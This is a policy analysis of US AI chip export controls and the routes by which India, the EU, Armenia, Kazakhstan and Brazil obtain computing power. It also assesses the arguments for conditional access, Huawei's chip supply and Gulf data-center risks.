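The Indian government's main program, the IndiaAI Mission, has 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) to spend over five years. Computing power gets 45.6 billion rupees, or 44 percent, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Most of this money subsidizes GPU use rather than buying chips for the state. The government selects private companies to buy and run the GPUs, then subsidizes the hourly price for approved startups and researchers. Users pay about 65 rupees (some 70 US cents) an hour, according to Sahdev's *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026).

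The companies had made more than 45,000 GPUs available by June 2026. If all were H100s, they would total about 712 million TPP, or 90 percent of the abandoned country cap. The real total is uncertain because the suppliers include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon.

Approved projects use much less than this. The Indian news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August. That would occupy 45,000 GPUs for less than nine days. It equals about three of the final training runs DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Teams building national AI models may have separate allocations, and the companies can sell the remaining hours to others. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the companies are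 likely to look for customers abroad.

India's government controls the subsidized computing hours but not the machines that provide them. It has also ordered its own 1.1-exaflop system, which would match about 1,100 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

Sahdev objects that the mission spends the largest share of its budget on the one input that gets cheaper every year and neglects data in Indian languages. He also calls GPUs a perishable purchase, but in this program the companies own most of the GPUs and bear the loss in value. The low usage is better support for his objection, because it suggests that a shortage of chips did not hold most projects back.

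### The European Union: no license, but little money committed

In July 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories," large data centers for training and running advanced models. Eighteen member states have joined the procurement. None of them is in a D group, so chips shipped to them need no license under the destination test.

Money is a bigger constraint. The Commission expects more than €30 billion in total, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to Qazinform's *EU opens race to build next generation AI Gigafactories*. However, Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion is committed. The funding rules explain this figure:

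| Type of project | Number | EU money in phase 1 | EU money in phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller | Up to 4 | Up to €100 million each | Up to €400 million each |
| Larger | Up to 3 | Up to €200 million each | Up to €800 million each |
| Total | Up to 7 | Up to €1 billion | Up to €4 billion |

Even if the EU pays for both phases in full, half of the promised public money has to come from national budgets.

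The required size is also modest. Libertatea's *Fabricile AI ale Europei primesc undă verde* reports that each site must match Europe's most powerful existing "AI factory," a public AI computing center, in the first phase and triple that capacity in the second. The benchmark may be JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs, each with roughly the TPP of an H100. A site three times as powerful would need about 21,000 B300s, which would draw some 36 megawatts before cooling. An American company has a license to bring about twice that many GPUs to Armenia. The Commission originally talked about 100,000 chips per gigafactory, which would need about 170 megawatts and a much larger grid connection.

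JUPITER also comes closest to being a completed national project. It cost about €500 million, and Germany paid half. In November 2026, it was still among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Its inauguration came nearly two years after the main contract, even though the German site needed no US license.

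The gigafactories will take longer. The Commission plans to choose the winners in early 2027, start construction later that year, and have the first sites running within 18 months of signing contracts. If it signs in September 2027, the first sites would be running by March 2029. Bidders may therefore have to plan around hardware that doesn't exist yet.

The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure the hardware. These letters help with supply but, unlike paid orders, don't reserve a place in the queue. The public will have relatively little control because private consortia will lead the projects. Governments will need contract terms that guarantee public users a share of the capacity, especially if private investors provide two-thirds of the money.

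### Armenia and Kazakhstan: licenses for an American company

Armenia and Kazakhstan are in group D:1, so exporting covered chips to them requires a license. Their largest approvals went to Firebird, a San Francisco company with an office in Yerevan.

Firebird got its first license for Armenia in November 2025. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan had personally asked President Trump to speed it up, presenting it as part of the peace deal Trump had brokered between Armenia and Azerbaijan, according to The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *Nvidia Chip Transfer Approved, Major AI Project ‘Confidently’ Moving Forward* (2025). This suggests that an appeal to the White House can still be necessary even with a presumption of approval.

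In February 2026, Firebird (2026) announced a license for 41,000 more GB300 GPUs during Vice President JD Vance's visit to Yerevan. Counting each GB300 as one GPU, they total 2.2 billion TPP, equivalent to about 140,000 H100s. The license covers more chips than either G42 or Humain received in November 2025.

Firebird's first site in Armenia opened in August. *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) lists 6,144 B200s, equivalent to about 14,000 H100s, and 15 megawatts of capacity. The answer engine company Perplexity is an early customer. Firebird plans to have more than 70,000 GPUs in Armenia by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia*. The opened site and the February license account for only about 47,000, so Firebird will probably need another license.

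The first phase cost $500 million, or about $81,000 per GPU including the building and power supply. The second phase works out at about $85,000 per GPU. At that price, a European gigafactory with 21,000 B300s would cost about $1.8 billion, and the maximum EU grant for a smaller project would cover about a third of that amount.

Firebird is raising debt and equity for the first phase, according to Commersant.ge's *AI startup Firebird gets US approval to use Nvidia chips*, so Armenia's government did not have to fund it. Armenian companies get about 20 percent of the capacity, and Firebird sells the rest to US-based firms doing business in the region. At the site that has opened, 20 percent is about 1,230 B200s. That is a useful amount for a small country, but Firebird owns and runs the machines, and the reported terms do not set a price for local users or give the state priority in an emergency.

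Kazakhstan is following the same path, with a larger role for a local company. Firebird has a license for 45,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs there and is building the data center with the national telecom operator, Kazakhtelecom, according to UA.News' *Firebird.ai receives license for 45,000 Nvidia GPUs for Kazakhstan*. The GPUs are equivalent to 102,000 to 153,000 H100s, depending on which Blackwell version Firebird buys. The first 50 megawatts should open in June 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *NVIDIA chief backs Kazakhstan’s ambition to export AI computing* (2026), while UA.News reports the third quarter.

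Kazakhstan wants to sell much of this capacity to Europe. A second project may give Kazakh users more computing power. Freedom Holding, a financial group that is building a data center in Astana, plans to launch a public GPU cloud for businesses and developers in 2027, starting with a cluster of B300s. Firebird's license does not cover this project, so the project's suppliers need their own.

Kazakhstan borders China and Russia, and in 2026 it joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, a Chinese-led organization for cooperation on AI. A draft State Department note would have barred WAICO members from Pax Silica, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said Central Asian countries could work with anyone on AI infrastructure. Brazil also belongs to WAICO, so membership alone cannot explain why BIS treats Brazil more strictly than Kazakhstan.

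### Brazil: a public machine that now needs a license

Brazil's national AI plan sets aside 23 billion reais (about $4.4 billion) through 2028. In August 2026, the government announced two computing projects under the plan. One will probably use American chips, and the other is a partnership with Chinese companies. The government said its strategy was to avoid depending on "a single company, technology or country," as translated from La Nación's *Brasil invertirá US$444 millones en IA*.

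The American-supplied project is a supercomputer for the northeastern state of Rio Grande do Norte, with a budget of 959 million reais (about $185 million). Officials expect Nvidia to supply the chips, according to China Economic Review's *Brazil splits new supercomputer project between US, China* (2026), and the target speed is 7,200 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. That is 115.2 million TPP, equal to 7,276 H100s or 2,133 B300s. The B300s would fill 30 racks and draw a little under 4 megawatts, which fits the 4 megawatts estimated in Exame's *Brasil juntou China e EUA para construir infraestrutura de IA* (2026).

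Brazil's AI supercomputer project was late before the new US rule came out. The foundation running the tender suspended it on October 29 to revise the technical requirements, and bidders will have 35 working days once it publishes the new version. In *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, Queiroz (2026) expects the choice of supplier to slip into 2027. The supplier may then take up to 520 days to deliver. If the two sides sign on March 1, 2027, the machine could arrive as late as August 2028, after the government's target of the end of 2027.

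Since November 19, the supplier has also needed a license to send covered chips to a Brazilian public laboratory. BIS does not exempt public buyers (Queiroz, 2026, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*). The supplier cannot complete the license application until the tender determines the seller and the chips, so most of the wait for a license will add to the tender's delay.

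This makes two of the tender's terms risky. Brazil would pay a third of the price, about 320 million reais, when it signs the contract. A financial guarantee covers that amount, but the government would do better to make the payment conditional on a license. The tender also gives 20 percent weight to production in Brazil. If the winner assembled servers there, it might import the chips under the manufacturing exception, but handing the finished servers to the laboratory would be a transfer within Brazil and would still need a license.

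Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) reports that the rule also provides for action against countries that tolerate evasion, including imposing import restrictions and moving them to a less favorable country group. The Brazilian government has set up a task force to assess the rule's effects.

If the license is approved, Brazil will own and run the machine, which is more control than Armenia has over Firebird's. But the tender requires the supplier to provide 5 percent of the capacity early, over the internet if necessary, and Queiroz found no clear requirement that those machines be in Brazil.

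### Substitutes for buying the leading chips

#### Chips below the thresholds

A buyer in any third country can avoid the license requirement by choosing weaker chips. Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of 2,368, falls just outside 3A090, but Brazil would need about 48,600 of them to match its planned supercomputer on TPP, compared with 2,133 B300s. The H20s alone would draw more than 19 megawatts at 400 watts each.

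The H20 is at less of a disadvantage for running finished models, because it has fast memory and each query needs only a few chips. A ministry could run a medium-sized open-weight model on a few dozen H20s. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP on renting to Chinese companies counts only chips covered by 3A090 and 4A090.

Gaming cards are another possibility, but Nvidia's software terms forbid most data center use of them. BIS could also restrict weaker chips by letter for another destination, as it did with the H20 for China.

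#### Renting from US clouds

A government with no chips can rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google without an export license. In Brazil, the new rule makes renting easier than buying because it exempts US cloud companies but not Brazilian ones (Exame, *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA*, 2026).

Whether renting is cheaper than buying depends mostly on how steadily the customer uses the chips. At Firebird's cost of $81,000, a GPU that runs nonstop for four years costs about $2.30 an hour before electricity and staff. If it runs a quarter of the time, the cost rises to $9.30 for each hour of use. A cloud company can rent out the idle hours to other customers, so renting suits a government that trains a model twice a year. A weather service that computes around the clock has more reason to own its machines.

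Indian developers have rented foreign cloud capacity to train models that the government presents as indigenous. ZenteiQ trained its Dhīr models from scratch on Google Cloud's tensor processing units, and others can run those models on isolated computers in India. But a customer that rents has to keep paying and has no machines left if the service ends.

#### Hosting in return for a share

Armenia's arrangement works for a country that has power and land but little money for chips. The US company handles the license application and finds most of the customers. US companies are exempt in the five countries on the November list, so a Malaysian or Brazilian government could get a share of local capacity sooner this way than by buying chips.

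The host has to accept a much larger data center than it needs. If Brazil's share were 20 percent, it would need a site with about 16,000 B200s to reserve as much computing power as its planned supercomputer would have. At the same power per GPU as Firebird's first Armenian site, that would take about 39 megawatts, ten times the supercomputer's estimated draw.

A percentage means little unless the contract specifies who may use the reserved capacity, the price and how quickly the host can claim it. The contract should also give the host a share of any later expansion with newer chips, or its 20 percent could end up as the oldest machines.

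#### Chinese accelerators

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative to US designs. The Ascend 910C, its leading model in 2025, runs at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 12,800, four-fifths of an H100's and less than a quarter of a B300's. Huawei compensates by linking many chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 chips was about 1.7 times as fast as an Nvidia rack with 72 B200s but used almost four times as much power. Countries with cheap electricity might accept the higher power use.

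Huawei's limited supply is a harder problem. Under Secretary Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Even if all 200,000 had been 910Cs, their combined TPP would have been only about 16 percent more than Firebird's February license for Armenia allowed. Kessler had reason to play down Huawei's output, but Epoch AI's low forecast for 2026 also suggests that supply is limited.

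Huawei publishes no export total, and foreign sales have been hard to confirm. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local project would install 3,000 Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Brazil offers firmer evidence of demand. Its state IT company, Serpro, tested Ascend chips in November 2025 and is negotiating a first delivery for the government's cloud, according to Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*. Serpro has no installation date yet. Brazil's national research network is also planning a computing center in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek. That project will cost 1.276 billion reais over five years and should start operating in July 2027, according to Correio Braziliense's *União anuncia pacote de R$ 2,2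 bilhões para ampliar soberania digital* (2026). The price also covers research and training for 3,000 people, so it is not directly comparable to the price of the American-supplied machine.

In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips were probably designed or made in violation of US export rules. Using them may therefore breach General Prohibition 10, even in a country where buying Nvidia chips needs no license. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke US rules, then changed the announcement to a warning about the risk of a violation. China's government condemned the guidance.

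BIS said that it did not intend to punish people who obtained such a chip only to analyze or evaluate its technical capabilities. Serpro's tests might qualify, although Serpro was also measuring the cost of adapting its own software. Running government services on the chips clearly would not qualify.

The United States would find it hard to collect a fine from Serpro, a Brazilian state company, but it has other leverage because Serpro plans to keep buying from Nvidia. BIS could treat an Ascend installation as a reason to refuse licenses for those orders, though the November rule does not list it as a factor.

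Buying from Huawei would give Brazil a supplier that, unlike AMD and Google, Washington does not license. But Brazil would then depend on Huawei for parts and software, and on Beijing for permission to export them. Buying from both Huawei and a US supplier would reduce the damage if either cut Brazil off, as long as the government could move its most important services between their machines.

### The routes compared

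| Route | US permission | Cost | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidize private GPUs (India) | None | 45.6 billion rupees budgeted for computing | State allocates subsidized hours; companies own the chips |
| Co-finance industry sites (EU) | None | Over €30 billion planned, about €1 billion committed | Depends on contracts with private consortia |
| Buy a public machine (Brazil) | License, case by case | 959 million reais | State owns and runs it; new chips need more licenses |
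| Host a US company for a share (Armenia) | License, presumption of approval | $4 billion for both phases, with private funding for the first | Local companies get 20 percent; Firebird owns and runs the site |
| Buy chips below the thresholds | None at present | Many more chips and much more power | Full control, but poor for training large models |
| Rent from a US cloud | None | Hourly fee | Customer runs its own jobs; provider can end the service |
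| Buy Chinese accelerators (Brazil) | BIS authorization for the chips it has named | 1.276 billion reais for the Rio project | Less exposed to US licensing; depends on Huawei and Beijing |

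## The argument for conditional access, and the objections

Washington could avoid deciding country by country who may buy chips. It could sell to anyone outside China and the other embargoed countries, no questions asked, or it could keep the chips at home. The case for supplying trusted partners on conditions depends on five premises:

1. The most capable AI requires large amounts of compute.
2. The United States controls enough of the world's supply to set terms.
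3. US officials can check whether buyers keep to the terms.
4. Buyers who face conditions or refusals will not turn to Chinese suppliers.
5. Powerful clusters in partner countries add more to US security than they put at risk.

Different people defend different parts of this argument. BIS assumes the claims about compute, supply and verification whenever it writes a license requirement, while Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues for clusters abroad. Critics who want freer sales mostly attack the claims about compute, supply or Chinese competition, while those who want to keep the chips in the United States attack the claims about verification and security.

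The argument depends most on the claim about US supply, because a buyer with a good alternative can ignore Washington's conditions. That claim is also the best supported, at least for the next few years. The claims about checking and security are the weakest.

### Compute and the most capable models

Chinese developers have built strong models despite four years of chip controls, which is the best reason to doubt that compute matters so much. The German broadcaster DW (2026) describes China's lag behind the United States as shrinking from up to five years to a few months.

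The size of the gap depends on the test. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models in April 2026. In July, a British and American test of cyberattack ability gave Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). By late November, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a benchmark index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. (The index had recently changed its method, so older scores are not comparable.)

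Compute could still matter even if the gap were small, because the Chinese companies had a lot of it. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Moonshot prefers to rent its training capacity abroad.

Chinese developers have also made real efficiency gains. Z.AI, another Beijing developer, says its GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size. But American developers can use similar methods on far more chips. Z.AI also still plans a successor with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4.

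The objection about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to answer. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team could reuse the results of expensive computing that OpenAI had already paid for.

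A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even if the official is right, someone needed the compute to train the stronger model, and distillation cannot reproduce all of its abilities. Distillation is a bigger problem for the policy than for the premise that compute matters, because conditions on chips in Abu Dhabi do not stop a Chinese company from querying an American model over the internet. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), also a Reuters report.

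Early signs of how the Remote Access Rule might affect Chinese developers support the premise. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, because capacity in China could not make up the difference. A source said the new restrictions could delay Z.AI's next flagship model from November into 2027. Tencent has also delayed its next model, and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

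Most of this is forecast, and the Reuters sources were speaking about a week after the rule took effect. Distillation had also become harder, which explains part of Z.AI's delay. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that losing American models' outputs mainly hurts the later training that refines a model between big releases, while losing overseas chips hurts the huge initial training runs behind a new flagship. If he is right, the clearest evidence will come around the middle of 2027, when Moonshot's next flagship could now arrive.

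The controls have much less effect on ordinary uses of AI. Jia Zijian, founder of an education technology company, told Agence France-Presse that they had barely affected Chinese firms building applications because very few train their own models (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*).

### China's own chips

Washington's power to set terms depends on what a buyer could get elsewhere, which mostly means Huawei. Epoch AI (2026) estimated what Huawei and Nvidia will produce this year:

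| 2026 output | Huawei | Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average chip, in H100 equivalents | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or about 6 percent at the end of Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

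Memory is the main bottleneck in China's production of AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading foundry, would soon have enough capacity to make the processors, but China has only begun to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, Epoch estimates that about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 750,000 use slower memory, which limits the tasks they do well. The other 510,000, about a third, depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

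Huawei would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output, if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers provided, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Forecasts of Chinese production can go out of date quickly. *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for 2026. Epoch's newer estimate implies about 3 million, since Huawei's main AI chips have two dies each. Yet even if Epoch's estimate is too low by half, Huawei would still be under 8 percent of Nvidia this year.

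A more serious worry is that the controls will make Chinese chips better. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix, attracting more developers. Epoch says Nvidia owes much of its own software advantage to this kind of feedback. Huawei still has a long way to go. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

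Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term while China becomes less vulnerable to later restrictions. Washington may be using up leverage it could not get back.

The American position also depends on allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the tools that chip plants need. The Match Act, one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders want in the annual defense bill, would have US officials negotiate with key allies before imposing controls on foreign toolmakers, Eastland reports.

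China's low chip output supports setting conditions on access, but it also makes smuggled chips more valuable and weak enforcement more damaging. Epoch's central estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2025 is 480,000 H100 equivalents, more than half of what it expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

### Checking the conditions

BIS inspects few sites, smugglers have allegedly fooled inspectors with fake servers, and the Malaysian government does not know who has the controlled chips in the country. Since the Megaspeed affair, members of both parties have also come to doubt the supplier that does much of the checking.

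After Nvidia's general counsel testified to two House committees, Representative Brian Mast said the company's controls had probably been those of "a video game chip making company," according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Republican chairman Tim Scott asked whether American companies could be trusted with the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

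Scott's doubt applies to more than Nvidia, because BIS exempts US-headquartered companies from the license requirement in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries.

In his written testimony for the hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. On November 30 it also announced that it would require customers outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to install Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software, which can show US auditors where the chips are.

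The requirement might catch a case like Megaspeed's, in which a cloud company could not account for its GPUs. It is less likely to catch a front company that poses as an ordinary buyer and gets its servers from a manufacturer.

Washington has also given up some of its own ability to check, since new shipments to G42 no longer carry license conditions. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) warns that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which may make it harder to protect the weights of advanced models there. The Remote Access Rule has since restored a limit on large Chinese customers, but BIS has not published replacements for the other conditions.

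Defenders can reply that checks only have to make diversion risky, and companies respond to risk. Within two weeks of BIS announcing the Remote Access Rule, The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

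If the reports are right, the rule changed what Nvidia and Moonshot did before BIS inspected anything. But Nvidia's halt would also hurt honest buyers, and a smuggler with no reputation to protect has less to lose than either company. The premise is roughly true of large, visible companies but doubtful for the small intermediaries behind most known smuggling cases.

### Whether buyers would turn to Huawei

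Huang told the Senate that the United States "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." The industry fears that controls will drive foreign buyers to rivals. Opponents of last year's proposed chip restrictions made the same argument, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, and wanted Washington to promote exports of American AI technology instead. If they are right, the damage would last, because moving software from one company's chips to another's is expensive.

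China is the critics' best evidence. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company's market share there had "dropped to zero," and Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, according to Tom's Hardware. (Nvidia has since made some licensed sales there.) But Chinese buyers had lost nearly all access to leading American chips, and Beijing was steering them toward domestic ones. A trusted partner faces paperwork, delay and perhaps an inspection, which are much weaker reasons to switch suppliers.

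Huawei's sales are also small by comparison. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was about $120 billion, or $12 billion roughly every nine days.

Even Moonshot, which has far more reason to switch to Chinese chips than a Brazilian or Malaysian buyer, has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe and has only made plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Huawei still has few confirmed foreign sales, and Chinese companies want most of the chips it makes.

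The premise may not hold into the 2030s. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That is more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, though it might still be a small share of the world total. A government that wants 5,000 H100 equivalents for its ministries would care little about Huawei's market share if Huawei had chips to sell.

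Buyers can also turn to China without buying Chinese chips, because Chinese developers publish open-weight models that a foreign ministry can run on Nvidia hardware. Soliman wants clear standards for chip exports partly so that emerging markets will choose US technology over Chinese alternatives, but supplying the chips doesn't determine which models people run on them.

### Clusters in partner countries

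Soliman argues that the country with more computing power will lead in AI, and that the United States has to build with partners abroad to "outscale China." The Gulf states offer cheap energy and plenty of capital, and US companies could serve customers in Asia and Africa from sites there that Washington has approved.

Few people dispute that American chips in Japan or Norway benefit security, and BIS imposes almost no conditions on buyers there. The premise matters most where Washington has doubts, and the Gulf is the hardest case.

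#### Ties to China

G42 promised to drop Huawei, but US intelligence agencies have warned about the Emirates' wider relationship with China, and members of Congress have repeated the warnings. According to Just Security, the country appears to have made no new security commitments in return for its July upgrade and no visible concessions on China or Russia. The condition that G42 become a US company could improve oversight, but G42 has not said how it would do so.

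Soliman answers that common security standards would keep Gulf clusters tied to American technology and prevent leaks, but the Commerce Department has not published any such standards.

#### Political change

Data centers last longer than most government policies. Just Security warned in July that the Emirati upgrade could be vulnerable if relations shifted or "leadership in Washington turns over." Democrats have since won control of Congress. BIS could take the Emirates off its favored list much faster than the Emirates could develop another source of chips.

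The United States also takes a risk, because it can't easily recover chips it has already sent. If a partner moved closer to Beijing, Washington could stop shipping new chips and spare parts, but most of the installed chips would probably still be working three years later. The most likely safeguard is that American companies own many of the machines.

#### Attacks during the Iran war

Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates early in the 2026 war. A ceasefire later collapsed, and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. When Just Security published its article in July, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

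The war also weakens the economic case for building there. Two researchers who co-wrote the article had modeled data center costs and found that, before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt site took about 22 months in the Emirates and two years in the United States. They then assumed that the war would delay construction by six months, raise building costs other than computing equipment by 10 percent, and add insurance worth 0.5 percent of the investment each year. With those changes, returns in the Emirates would probably fall below US returns. For the $30 billion Stargate UAE project, insurance at that rate would cost $150 million a year.

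The Emirates may also have trouble keeping skilled staff. A workforce report cited by Just Security estimated that only about 15 percent of the country's AI workers had studied there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia, which may make it easy for many of the Emirates' workers to leave.

The attacks matter because the United States would lose computing capacity in a crisis, when it might need it most. This risk differs from diversion because bombing a data center does not give China any chips. G42's reported plan to spread out later phases of its campus would reduce the danger from attacks but could make it harder to run the sites as one large cluster.

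Whether Gulf clusters add to American capacity depends on what limits construction. If American companies have enough chips but lack power, a data center in Abu Dhabi puts more chips to work. If chips are scarce, sending them to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for American buyers.

### Should American buyers come first?

The GAIN AI Act would have written that concern into law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored it, and the Senate included it in the defense bill it passed in October 2025. Under the bill, a chipmaker applying for an export license would have had to certify that:

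- it had offered the chips to US buyers first;
- it had no backlog of US orders, and the export would not create one;
- foreign buyers were not getting better prices or terms;
- foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with US companies outside their own home market.

The GAIN AI Act mainly covered China and other countries of concern, so it would not have made Nvidia serve a Texas company before a Polish one. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, it also covered countries that host, or plan to host, a military or intelligence base linked to a country of concern, which might have included some third countries.

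Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies based his argument on scarcity. He told Transformer that many more customers want Nvidia's chips than TSMC can supply, so without controls, Nvidia's sales to China would have left fewer chips for other customers. Nvidia replied that the bill tried "to solve a problem that does not exist" and would restrict competition worldwide. Huang had earlier said on an earnings call that "everything is sold out," though Nvidia later distinguished between chip sales and cloud rentals.

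In 2025, negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense law after a lobbying effort that Nvidia led and the White House backed. The House version of the bill had no matching provision. BIS adopted a similar idea in January 2026, when it began requiring exporters of H200-class chips to China to certify that there was enough US supply.

Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, is blunter and would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an early version 42 to 2 in January, over the objections of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill is now one of the three headed for the defense package.

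In his December testimony, Huang said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against that idea. Huang replied that he did not know the details of the GAIN AI bill.

The scarcity argument is fairly weak for trusted partners at today's volumes. The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain totaled about 238,000 H100 equivalents, counting each GB300 as one GPU, or about 1 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The 500,000 chips a year in the draft Emirati deal would have been about 5 percent if they had all been B200s. American buyers might notice exports on that scale, but the United States already receives more than three-quarters of the world's new AI compute, and four-fifths of the chips in the draft deal would have gone to US companies, with the rest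 going to G42.

### Favored buyers and unrelated favors

The other broad objection comes from countries that are not favored. In 2025 the European Commission raised a version of it against the AI Diffusion Rule, which put fewer than half of the EU's members in the top tier. These countries worry that early access attracts data centers, customers and engineers, which help a country get more chips later, while others fall further behind. With world capacity more than doubling each year, a delay of a year or two is a serious setback.

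For most poorer countries outside the D groups, money and electricity are probably bigger obstacles to getting compute than BIS export controls. Kenyan companies, for example, can already import chips without a license, so abolishing the controls would not give Kenya a cluster.

The objection applies more strongly to the way Washington bargains with the countries it does restrict. Some concessions, such as dropping Huawei or accepting inspections, are about the chips, but others are not. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the Emirati sales only after pressing the country to fulfill its investment pledges. A poorer country with better security may not be able to match such pledges.

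The Trump administration can reply that governments trade favors all the time, and that investment ties a partner to the United States. That is a reasonable defense of a trade deal but a worse one of a security policy, because other countries will conclude that money counts for more than security. The Emirates' purchase of a stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company makes that conclusion harder to dispel, even though nobody has shown that the purchase affected a license. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek the same treatment as the Emirates.

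Soliman supports the Gulf sales, but he has also asked for the security requirements to be published so that every partner has to meet the same standard. This remedy would do the most to answer critics of the sales. Saudi Arabia could see which requirements it doesn't meet, and Malaysia could dispute a refusal. The Commerce Department would have less room to bargain, which may be one reason it has not published them.
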